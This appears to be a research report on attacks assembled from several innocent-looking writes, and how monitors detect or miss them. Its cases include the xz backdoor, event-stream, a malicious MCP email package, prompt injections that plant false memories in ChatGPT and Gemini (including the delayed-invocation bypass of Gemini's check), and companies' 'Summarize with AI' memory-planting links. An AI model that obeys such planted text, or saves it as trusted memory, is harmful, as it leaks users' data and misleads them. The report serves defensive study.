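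By the end of December 2022, Tan was merging changes directly. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023, Tan published a first release and arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software.

The main technical steps came over the following year:

| Date | Write | How it got through |
|---|---|---|
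| June 22, 2023 | A change to how the library chooses its fastest routine at start-up, which later gave the backdoor a way in | Collin merged it as a speed improvement and reworked part of it |
| July 7, 2023 | A setting that stops OSS-Fuzz from testing that feature | Tan gave a plausible technical reason |
| February 23, 2024 | Hidden code inside test files | The project already had many test files with no readable source |
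| February 24, 2024 | An altered build script that installs the hidden code | It was in the release archive but not in the repository |

The June 2023 change came from someone named Hans Jansen. This person's only other known activity online was in March 2024, when they asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest backdoored release.

The last write completed the backdoor. The backdoor affected OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, on systems such as Debian and Fedora. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but the developers of these systems had modified it to work with another component that does. On an affected server, the attacker could run any command without logging in.

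Of the cases here, xz comes closest to a compositional attack. The test files did nothing without the build script, the script had nothing to install without the files, and the hidden code relied on the June 2023 change to take effect. Removing any of the three would apparently have stopped the attack as built, although the timeline includes no such test. The backdoor would have worked without the July change, so that change isn't a piece under the leave-one-out test, but it made discovery less likely. A monitor that looks only for necessary pieces would ignore such writes.

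However, two of the three pieces, the test files and the build script, were not innocent. They contained disguised code and got through because nobody examined them closely enough. Only the June 2023 change resembles change A in the supplier example, because a careful reviewer could have read all of it and still approved it.

The attack also depended on a write by strangers, the modification to OpenSSH. On February 29, 2024, a developer proposed that the component between OpenSSH and liblzma stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to remove unnecessary links. The project merged the proposal on March 5, and the change would apparently have defeated the attack. Defenders can therefore break a harmful combination without knowing that it exists, by reducing the dependencies between parts of a system.

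Cross-item monitoring of the repository would have missed the final piece, a script that was only in the release archive. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the script, but release archives normally contain some generated files, so an extra file alone wasn't suspicious. A two-person rule like SLSA's would have required Tan to get approval for the test files, but the approver would have had no readable source to check, and the rule would not have covered the archive. After the discovery, Arch Linux switched to building the software from the repository.

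Within days, on March 4, a memory-checking tool began reporting errors in the new library on systems related to Red Hat. Tan, who was both the attacker and the person handling the reports, responded with a false fix on March 8, then replaced the backdoor files the next day, giving an innocent explanation.

The programmer Andres Freund found the backdoor because remote logins had become slow. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from the memory-checking tool. He compared how the program ran with the backdoor active and inactive, much like the removal tests on agent memory, and traced the delay to the hidden code. He did not report the problem to the xz project because someone there appeared to be involved. He notified Debian and a private security list on March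 28, 2024, and published his findings the next day. By then, the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems.

Twenty-nine months passed between the first patch and the disclosure, but there was a working backdoor to find for only the last 34 days. Freund also noticed that no test in the first backdoored release used the new test files. Software could check for unused test files automatically, although old projects may contain many of them for ordinary reasons.

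Other investigators looked for patterns in Tan's work once they knew whom to suspect. An Openwall mailing-list post (2024) compared the sizes of Tan's commits across their recorded time zones. Commits from the usual zone were small on average, and the writer suspected that recent ones from another zone marked the start of serious work on the attack. A monitor could make the same comparison in advance, but honest contributors also travel and sometimes submit large changes.

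### Two packages that turned harmful

The 2018 event-stream attack also began with a helpful newcomer. The package was popular on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. According to *The event-stream vulnerability*, published by CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software, a contributor called right9ctrl made a series of useful changes, and the original author then gave them ownership of the package.

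That September, the new owner released a version that required another package, flatmap-stream, which contained code to steal cryptocurrency. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* dates this change to September 9, five days later than CNCF does. The code targeted Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet, and looked for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay's developers first said no released version contained the code, but later confirmed that several did.

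This case is mainly a harmless record followed by a harmful release. The theft would have worked without right9ctrl's earlier contributions, which served only to win control of the package. The malicious code was also dormant outside Copay's development set-up, so anyone who tested it elsewhere would have seen nothing wrong. A reviewer who read only the change to event-stream would have seen a new dependency, but not the code that carried out the theft. As in xz, the attacker disguised part of the code as test data, probably because reviewers rarely read test data.

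The harmful release went unnoticed for about ten weeks. An unexplained warning from another program prompted an investigation in October. According to the security company Snyk, a user named Ayrton Sparling reported the strange dependency on November 20, and npm's security team learned of it on November 26.

The postmark-mcp case of 2025 was much simpler. This npm package let an AI assistant send email through a service called Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package. It used MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard way to connect AI assistants to other software. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, added one line that secretly copied every email to an outside address.

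Koi Security, which sells tools for checking software, reports that its own system flagged the release because the package's behaviour had changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25, so the harmful version was public for eight days before the disclosure. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but Koi notes that this did not protect people who had already installed it.

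ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15. If that is right, the developer published all 15 harmless versions within about two days. A check that treated a high version number as a sign of reliability would have been easy to fool. The date also casts doubt on Koi's estimate of the damage, which assumed that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week. A ten-day-old package would hardly have had time to establish a steady weekly figure.

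A reviewer could have rejected the extra line by itself, without combining several writes. But comparing a release with earlier versions is a form of cross-item monitoring that takes little effort, and Freund in effect made such a comparison when he noticed that logins had slowed down. Systematically testing each release against the previous one might have caught both attacks, though the tests would have missed event-stream unless someone ran them in Copay's set-up. They would also raise many false alarms, because new releases usually change behaviour on purpose.

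### Planted memories in deployed assistants

Most public cases involving AI assistants are demonstrations by security researchers. The best-known are by Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red. In May 2024, he told OpenAI that a web page could get ChatGPT to save false memories about a user. OpenAI closed the report, treating it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

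A month later he reported a more serious version in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A single planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send the contents of later conversations to an attacker. OpenAI had already added a check against this kind of leak to the web version, but not to the Mac app. In September 2024, OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out, but websites and documents could still plant memories.

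Google's Gemini had an earlier check, which generally blocked the use of sensitive tools, including memory, while Gemini processed material from an untrusted source. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how a document could get around this by delaying the action until the user's next message, so that Gemini treated saving the memory as the user's own request. Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024, and Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. The demonstration became public in February 2025, when OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) recorded it in a database of AI incidents and hazards.

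Gemini's check failed because it took too little account of the conversation before the latest message. Rehberger proposes that once a conversation contains untrusted material, the assistant should ask the user to confirm every sensitive action. This is a history-based rule like those Schneider described. It is easy to enforce, but users who often work with outside documents would get many confirmation requests and might start approving them without thinking.

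*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an attack that placed hostile text in the title of a calendar invitation. The text had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and then it affected only that session. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to make an attack persist. Some of the seven were still present with GPT-5.

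Rehberger's attacks and those in the calendar study each depended on one planted item, so none was compositional. They also don't show how long a real attack would last or who would notice it, because the researchers ended and disclosed their own attacks. Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory, which gives an attentive user one chance to object.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial gain. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. Many were behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including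 a security vendor, and free tools made the buttons easy to create.

These were attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says only that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports. Each attempt was contained in a single link, so reviewing items one at a time could catch it. Microsoft recommends searching for links whose text contains words such as "remember" or "trusted source". All the attempts it found contained such wording, but this search can't reveal how many others are phrased differently.

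Microsoft also raises a possibility closer to a compositional attack. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums. If an assistant has stored a memory that the site is trustworthy, it may also trust a harmful comment that a stranger posts there later. The memory or the comment alone might not be enough to cause harm. Microsoft reports no case of this happening.

In August 2026, several news sites covered Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an analysis published by the security company Forcepoint. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the main example is a hypothetical dormant attack. An assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a certain firm as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that firm.

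Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source and a risk score, which rises if the entry introduces an unfamiliar supplier or is written to set future behaviour. If a new entry contradicts an old one, the system holds it until the user confirms it. In the travel example, the contradiction check would work only if the assistant already had a supplier on record. The risk score would still rise for an unfamiliar supplier, but it would do so for every legitimate new supplier too. TechRadar adds that scoring makes an attack harder but doesn't change how much the assistant trusts an entry that gets through.

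None of these reports describes a confirmed compositional attack on an assistant's memory outside a laboratory. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 doesn't count because it was split into requests to a model, not stored writes. Among the cases here, xz is the only real attack that comes close to passing the leave-one-out test.

### A decade of invented history

The longest case is a hoax on Chinese Wikipedia. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how a woman using the name Zhemao created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, mostly about medieval Russia. Her central inventions included a great silver mine at the real town of Kashin and a series of wars over the mine. She mixed them with real people and events, and wrote in the dull style of an encyclopedia.

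The false edits started by January 17, 2010, according to the Wikipedia investigation quoted by IFLScience, and continued until June 2022. Zhemao began with Chinese history and turned to Russia in 2012. She later said she wrote most of the false articles to fill gaps left by the first few. She controlled at least four accounts that vouched for one another and falsely claimed to have a degree in Russian history.

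Editors usually checked that an article cited proper sources and wasn't obviously copied, but not whether obscure sources supported the text. Her article on Soviet deportations of Chinese people passed even the closer review for "featured" status, and translations appeared on the English, Arabic and Russian Wikipedias.

The articles supported one another, but the hoax was not compositional in the strict sense, because an article about a mine that never existed is false by itself, and the invented wars would be false without it. The other articles made each falsehood more believable, as the supporting facts did in Liang and colleagues' attack on knowledge graphs. Zhemao said that she wrote the articles to learn about history, so she may not have intended any harm.

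A novelist called Yifan discovered the hoax while looking for ideas. He noticed that the Russian versions of the articles were much shorter or didn't exist. A footnote about medieval mining also led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. Both clues came from outside Chinese Wikipedia. A monitor that only compared the site's articles with one another would have found them consistent, and one that counted the accounts supporting a claim would have counted the same person four times. A reviewer who opened the mining footnote could have caught the problem in a single article.

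By June 17, 2022, editors had deleted most of the invented articles, keeping a few that other contributors had improved, and had reverted Zhemao's changes to other articles. The official notice warned that affected entries might remain and that false information might have spread to other platforms. Copies of a planted note in an agent's memory create the same problem, because they can remain after the original is deleted.

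### What case reports leave out

Case reports can't give a detection rate, because they include only the attacks that someone found. If investigators have found $d$ attacks and missed $u$, the detection rate is

$$\frac{d}{d+u}.$$

For the three software cases, $d = 3$. The rate would be 100% if there were no other such attacks and 10% if there were 27 more. The reports contain no information about $u$.

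Case reports also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because people rarely publish investigations that found nothing. Freund found a backdoor by investigating slow logins, but most slow programs have an ordinary explanation.

Known cases probably differ from undetected ones. The xz backdoor slowed logins, the event-stream attack caused an unexplained warning, and Zhemao's footnote had nothing to do with medieval mining. An attacker who avoided such mistakes would be less likely to appear in a case report. Long-running attacks are also missing from the record until someone discovers them, so the durations of known cases are likely to understate how long attacks last.

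Outsiders with no security role were able to expose the compromises of xz and Chinese Wikipedia because anyone could inspect the repository and the articles. An assistant's memory is normally visible only to its user and the company that runs the assistant, so the absence of confirmed compositional attacks on agent memory is weak evidence that they are rare.

A better estimate requires re-examining a complete set of past writes, including those nobody had reported, as Linux developers did with one university's contributions in 2021.

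## Real vulnerabilities and re-reviews in software histories

### The Linux re-review

Thousands of people contribute changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by emailing patches. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent four patches under false names to test whether reviewers would notice planted flaws. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". According to the timeline in *Trust and the Linux kernel* (Kroah-Hartman, 2025), they did this without the developers' consent or an ethics review.

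One of the four was a valid change by mistake, and the developers accepted it. They rejected the other three. Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, takes this as evidence that review works, but adds that the developers were lucky. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sometimes rejected a patch for reasons other than its planted flaw. A count of rejections would therefore overstate how often reviewers found the real problem, as it would with the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit. The researchers didn't spread any flaw over several patches, so this wasn't a test of compositional attacks.

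The developers' later response is more useful for retrospective audits. On April 6, 2021, someone at the university sent more patches, which were of poor quality. Kroah-Hartman took them for another experiment and called for rejecting everything from the university. On April 21 he proposed removing 190 of its earlier changes from the kernel and listed 68 more that needed manual review first (Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*). A day later, Kees Cook of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board wrote that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith (Cook (2021), in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*).

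The board then organised a re-review of 435 changes associated with the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results from the board's report of May 5:

| Result | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80% |
| Incorrect and still in need of a fix | 39 | 9% |
| Already fixed by later changes | 25 | 6% |
| No longer relevant | 12 | 3% |
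| Made before the research group existed | 9 | 2% |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |

The second and third rows add up to 64 faulty changes, or about 15%. Kroah-Hartman puts the share at about 20%, but that figure counts every change outside the first row, including the nine that predate the research group.

The re-review found 39 mistakes that had passed the original review and that nobody had corrected since. It also confirmed that none of the three patches with planted flaws had entered the kernel. The developers couldn't have worked out from the code alone which mistakes were deliberate. They relied partly on the university's researchers to identify their own test patches, help that a real attacker would not have given. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that all its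 patches from before August 9, 2020 were honest attempts to fix bugs, as were the April 2021 patches that provoked the ban. If that is right, Kroah-Hartman had mistaken poor work for an attack.

The number of mistakes doesn't reveal intent either. In 2021, developers marked 17% of the kernel's 79,662 commits as fixes for earlier ones. That figure isn't directly comparable to the university's 15%, which counts faulty changes rather than fixes. Kroah-Hartman also observes that the most prolific developers write the most bugs over time. Mistakes are so common in honest work on the kernel that a faulty change is very weak evidence of an attack.

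### What the re-review cost

Ninety-five developers took part, and the main work lasted about two weeks. The published accounts don't give the total hours. If each change took half an hour to read, all 435 would take about 218 hours, not counting time to write fixes. At that rate, the kernel's commits for 2021 alone would take 183 times as long, so an audit of this kind needs a way to choose which changes to re-read.

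The developers used the contributors' email addresses, which is convenient but easy to evade. The test patches had come from other addresses. After the board's report, the University of Minnesota disclosed one more private address, which a visiting student had used to send four patches. The developers had accepted none of the four.

Removing everything under suspicion would have been quicker, but it would have brought back bugs that the university's patches had fixed. Kroah-Hartman (2021) describes the final set of changes in *"Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review*. It had seven plain removals and 31 cases in which the developers removed a change and then fixed the original problem properly. They merged all but a few of these, which people had asked to drop. The repairs reached the main kernel on May 20 and the last of the older supported versions on June 3, six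 weeks after the review began. Agents that repaired their own memories in *MemSecBench* often lost good notes along with the bad one, and the developers avoided the equivalent mistake only by reading each change.

The affair also damaged trust. Edge quotes a maintainer, Guenter Roeck, who said it had made him much less inclined to accept small bug fixes from people he didn't know. Most such people are honest, and a project that turns them away loses their fixes. Under the kernel's later guidelines, researchers should explain how they found a problem, why their change is correct and how they tested it, which at least gives a reviewer something to check.

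The board's results categorize each change individually. The re-review therefore repeated the per-item review with better information, because the reviewers knew whose work to doubt and what had happened to the code since. The 435 changes form 94,395 pairs, and the results don't show whether anyone looked for pairs that were harmful only together.

### Flaws that took several reasonable changes

Such combinations arise in ordinary software. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) contains 15 flaws in Python projects, each formed over two or more commits that looked reasonable by themselves. Nine were rated critical in severity and six high.

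The search began with 1,200 public security advisories for Python packages. Majumdar could trace 696 of them to a fix on GitHub, and 80 of those fixes changed at least two Python files. A program then traced the repaired lines to the earlier commits they came from. Majumdar took the 30 candidates whose lines came from the most commits, and the program traced 23 of these to more than one. Majumdar read the history of 21 candidates by hand and kept 15. In four of the six rejected candidates, the vulnerability was already complete in the first version of the code. The other two involved a visibly dangerous commit.

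The selection makes it impossible to say how common such flaws are. The figure of 23 out of 30 is high because Majumdar had already picked the candidates with the most commits behind them. The figure of 15 out of 1,200 would be too low if the advisories nobody read by hand also contained such flaws.

On average, 3.1 commits contributed to each flaw, close to the median of three pieces in *PRWeaver*. The time from the first contributing commit to the last ranged from 21 to 1,342 days, with a median of 58 and a mean of 245. For nearly half of these flaws, a monitor that kept only the last two months of changes would no longer have had the first commit when the last was made.

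Some of the 15 might fail the leave-one-out test. Majumdar required that the danger depend on at least two commits, but judged this by reading the code and didn't rebuild the software without each commit in turn. One flaw was mainly that more than 200 endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests) didn't check whether the user had permission. If several commits had added these endpoints, removing one commit would have left the endpoints from the others exposed.

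Majumdar doesn't suggest that anyone planted these flaws, and the obvious explanation is that developers failed to notice how their changes would interact. But an attacker would aim for the same pattern, and the three necessary pieces of the xz backdoor arrived over a similar period, 247 days. A monitor that finds a harmful combination therefore can't distinguish an attack from an accident by the number of pieces, the gaps between them or their innocent appearance. The distinction doesn't affect the repair, because the hole is equally open to outsiders either way, but it matters a great deal for what happens to the contributors, as the Minnesota affair showed when a ban covered a whole university.

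### Why scanners missed most of them

Majumdar ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on the 15 flaws. These tools check code against a set of rules about dangerous patterns, without running the code. They caught two flaws when they scanned the contributing commits one at a time, and the same two plus two more when they scanned the whole codebase as it stood just before the fix.

Majumdar concludes that 87% of the flaws are invisible to commit-by-commit scanning, and gives the separation between commits as a cause in every case. But separation was not the main obstacle, since a scan of the whole codebase still missed 11 of the 13 flaws that the first scan missed. The scanners had no rule that recognised those 11, even with the commits combined.

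Majumdar's analysis of the failures supports this reading. The scanners mostly look for the names of functions known to be dangerous. In four cases the project had wrapped the dangerous operation in its own function, whose name matched none of the scanners' rules. Three other flaws were missing checks, which leave no dangerous call for a rule to match. Majumdar seems wrong, though, to argue that even a perfect analysis of the whole codebase would need to track past commits to find the flaws. Once the last commit is in, the dangerous path runs through the current code, and an analyser can follow it there. A record of past commits would be more useful for warning developers before the last commit arrives.

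The scanners' two commit-by-commit detections are unconvincing. Developers would tend to dismiss one alert because the commits it flagged were described as security fixes. The other was a low-severity warning about a hardcoded secret key in the program with the 200 open endpoints, not about the endpoints themselves. Majumdar counts the endpoint flaw as caught in the main results but as missed in the analysis of failures. Counting it as missed throughout would lower the totals to one and three, assuming the second scan produced only the same warning.

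It is also unclear how different the two scans were. For the first, Majumdar retrieved the project as it stood at each contributing commit. If the scanners read all the files and not just the changed lines, the scan at the last of these commits already covered every piece. In that case, splitting would explain little of the difference between two and four.

With only 15 flaws, the true detection rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 40% for the first scan and 8% to 55% for the second. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that flaws spread over several commits are harder for scanners to find than other serious Python flaws. The four rejected flaws that came from a single commit could have served as a very small comparison group, but the paper gives no scanner results for them.

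Majumdar alone judged which commits contributed and whether each looked harmless. Majumdar later repeated three of the 15 without consulting the original notes and reached consistent answers, but nobody else checked them. Other tools might do better than these two. Majumdar names CodeQL, which follows data between functions and so might detect flaws that the wrappers hide. POSTURA, Majumdar's own tool, which updates a map of possible threats with each commit, found three of the five flaws it was tried on, but five cases are too few to judge it by, especially without a false-alarm rate.

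### Judging the contributor instead of the code

Since the code doesn't reveal intent, a monitor might look at who made a change and whether it was unusual for them. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) presents an early tool of this kind, which does not analyze the code. It checks, for example, whether a commit is unusually large for its author, whether it alters build or configuration files, whether the author has worked on those files before, and how long the author has been contributing. It flags a commit that breaks a large enough share of its rules.

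The researchers could find only 15 repositories with a known malicious commit and enough surviving data. The tool flagged the malicious commit in eight of them (53%). Thirteen of the 15 had the same malware, which spreads by altering project files on developers' computers, so the result mostly measures how well the tool detects that one program. The people who submitted those commits were probably victims who didn't know the malware was there. A judgement about the contributor can therefore also go wrong when an honest person submits a malicious change.

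In a separate test on 100 ordinary repositories, the tool used a stricter setting and flagged fewer than 5% of commits in 99 of them and fewer than 1% in 56. These rates look low enough to be practical. To be flagged, a commit had to break half of the rules in this test, but only a third in the test on malicious commits. At the stricter setting, the tool would have missed the harmful commit in event-stream, one of the eight it caught, because that commit broke exactly a third of the rules.

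At the looser setting, false alarms were more frequent. The table shows the three malicious repositories with more than 100 commits.

| Repository | Commits | Flagged | Malicious commit among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimap | 1,662 | 72 | no |
| event-stream | 291 | 11 | yes |
| pacman-java_ia | 119 | 10 | yes |

Two of the ten flagged commits in the last repository were the ones that removed the malware. Gonzalez and colleagues also chose both settings by trying several on the same repositories they reported results for, so the tool would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

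All seven malicious commits that the tool missed came from authors it rated as trusted. The malicious commit in event-stream did too, but the tool caught it for other reasons. Someone who spends two years on useful patches, as the xz attacker did, would also earn that rating. When the researchers examined 34 flagged commits in the web framework Angular.js, they found that most were changes to development tools. They concluded that a maintainer couldn't tell whether to act on the tool's reports, because the reports gave too little insight into why a contributor had made a change.

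### What practitioners say

Practitioners who protect software supply chains report the same difficulty. The Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a US research centre, holds private meetings with them and publishes summaries that don't identify the speakers. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) summarises the September 2024 meeting, which twelve practitioners from nine companies attended. None of them could point to a good way of detecting malicious commits. They also discussed compositional attacks, and the summary lists how to detect them as an open question.

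The practitioners did have some partial measures. One was to ban binary files from a repository, because reviewers can't read them. Another was to require several reviewers, but many open-source projects have only one or two active maintainers. One participant compared detecting malicious commits to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish, which Harrison and colleagues' theorem also relies on. The comparison rules out a perfect detector but not an imperfect one.

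*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later, ten practitioners from eight organisations still found it very hard to judge intent from a single commit. They suggested that a reviewer might also need to consider the contributor's history and the change's later effects. Some proposed watching for commits at unusual hours, unexpected changes to files, or a sudden switch of the cryptographic keys that identify a contributor. *Anomalicious* had used some similar signals, with the weaknesses described above.

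Another proposal was to compare what a package can do before and after a change, such as whether it can now open files, start other programs or use the network. The summary includes no test of this idea, but it suits compositional attacks better than searching for suspicious behaviour does. In the supplier example, neither change looks suspicious, but both would appear in the comparison as new permissions. A reviewer would still have to work out what the two permissions allow together. The comparison would also depend on how much detail it recorded about each ability. A record that listed only "sends email" would have been the same before and after the harmful line was added to postmark-mcp.

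## What banks and auditors have learned from split payments

Structuring is the splitting of a cash transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report to the government. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a drug dealer splits $38,000 into four deposits of $9,500 on different days, no single deposit passes the limit, and a clerk who handles only one has no reason to object. Banks and investigators have worked on this problem for decades, so there is evidence of how useful their monitoring is and whom it wrongly accuses. Studies of agent memory and code provide very little evidence of that kind.

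### The rules against splitting

Banks' reports of cash transactions go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). That report is by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, the IRS. A bank must add up the cash transactions a customer makes in a day. If someone deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must report $11,000.

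This rule doesn't cover deposits on different days. For those, the government relies on a second kind of report, which a bank must file when it notices activity that might point to money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. A run of $9,900 deposits could prompt one. The usual minimum for these reports is $5,000, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Both kinds of report create a record that investigators can search, but they don't stop the deposit, so a false alarm creates only some paperwork until somebody acts on it.

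Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code also makes the splitting itself an offence if it is done to evade the report. The text in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten years if the person is also breaking another US law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

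A series of deposits that are each legal can be illegal because of the purpose behind it, and prosecutors don't have to show that the money came from a crime. A bank's records don't contain that purpose, so a monitor can only infer it.

### What the depositor has to know

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's case summary, *Ratzlaf v. United States*, he returned with $100,000 in cash, and an employee told him that casinos and banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. He then bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from several banks.

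Ratzlaf had split the money, and he knew about the reports. The dispute was whether the government also had to prove he knew that splitting it was a crime, because the law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully". The Justice Department notes that appeals courts had agreed on how to read this until 1993, when one court let defendants argue that they hadn't known structuring was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, Justice Ginsburg (1994) wrote for a five-to-four majority that the government had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

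Congress responded by deleting the word "willfully" from the structuring law, as Williams describes in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. The government must now prove that a person split transactions, knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. Someone who did what Ratzlaf did would probably lose today. A shopkeeper who had never heard of the report should still win, but a bank can't tell the two apart from a list of deposits.

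### A rolling total

A bank can look for splitting over several days by keeping a rolling total for each account. If $d_i$ is the cash deposited on day $i$, the total for the seven days up to day $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t-6}^{t} d_i.$$

Suppose a bank flags any account whose deposits total more than $25,000 with no single day above $10,000. The table compares the drug dealer's deposits, in dollars, with those of a shop that banks its takings every day except Sunday. The rule and the deposits are invented.

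| Day | Dealer's deposit | Dealer's seven-day total | Shop's deposit | Shop's seven-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| 2 | 0 | 9,500 | 4,900 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 9,200 | 18,700 | 5,300 | 15,300 |
| 4 | 0 | 18,700 | 5,000 | 20,300 |
| 5 | 9,800 | **28,500** | 5,400 | **25,700** |
| 6 | 0 | **28,500** | 6,100 | **31,800** |
| 7 | 0 | **28,500** | 0 | **31,800** |
| 8 | 9,500 | **28,500** | 5,200 | **31,900** |

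The bank flags both accounts on day 5. Raising the limit doesn't help. The shop's total climbs higher than the dealer's, so any limit low enough to flag the dealer also flags the shop. The shop will also stay above the limit as long as business is normal.

A rule triggered by several deposits just under $10,000 would not flag this shop, but it would still flag a busier one that takes in about $9,500 a day. It might also flag a shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, since the owner has good reason to deposit the cash before it reaches that amount.

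To tell the two customers apart, the bank needs to know more than their deposits, such as what each business sells and how long it has banked this way. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was working on higher reporting thresholds that would account for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This would help established shops, but also anyone patient enough to build a harmless record first, as the attackers of xz and event-stream did.

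### How much the reports are used

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). That is almost 46,000 a day. GAO also found that law enforcement agencies used only a small portion of them.

The number of reports may be high partly because the Treasury set the limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that an adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The fixed limit therefore covers more ordinary business every year, and the number of reports has grown by about 62% since 2002.

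In an earlier review, GAO reported that if both limits had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports but only 21% fewer reports of suspicious activity. About two thirds of the cash reports were therefore for amounts between $10,000 and $20,000. Industry groups liked the idea of higher limits, while law enforcement agencies worried that they would lose useful intelligence.

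The agencies could be right even though they use few of the reports. An investigator who starts with a suspect can search years of old filings for that person's name, and nobody knows in advance which filings will matter. The logs an auditor needs to trace a bad memory entry are similar, since most of their lines will never be read either. But the benefit is hard to measure because agencies have trouble linking the reports to case outcomes, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*.

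In a later audit, TIGTA found that the IRS programme for enforcing the Act had spent about $97 million and assessed about $39 million in penalties. These figures leave out any crimes the programme deterred, which nobody can count.

### Seizures from people with lawful money

TIGTA's 2017 audit examined cases in which investigators treated a pattern of deposits as sufficient reason to act. The IRS needed only probable cause to seize money it suspected someone of structuring. The government could then keep the money through civil forfeiture, without a criminal conviction, if it showed that a violation was more likely than not.

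The auditors randomly sampled 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. They could determine where the money came from in 278 of them.

| What the auditors found | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Money from a crime, or used in one | 26 | 9% |
| Lawful money, but a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Lawful money and no other offence established | 231 | 83% |

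The government kept $17.1 million from the people in the last row. Of the 252 cases with lawful money, 210 involved businesses, mostly ones that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, shops and petrol stations.

Some of the owners may well have broken the law, because splitting deposits to avoid the report is an offence even when the money was earned legally. But the IRS's stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of the seizures didn't serve that purpose. The sample probably makes the method look somewhat worse than it was, because cases with strong evidence of drug dealing or fraud may have been pursued under other laws.

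Agents generally interviewed the owners only after the seizure, often on the same day and before the owners knew about it. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic defence or explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that the agents had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took her case to judgment. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline, so no court ruled on whether the pattern in any of these accounts proved structuring.

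The agencies also had a financial reason not to look hard for innocent explanations, because those that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the forfeited money. Other agencies received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from fiscal 2012 to 2015.

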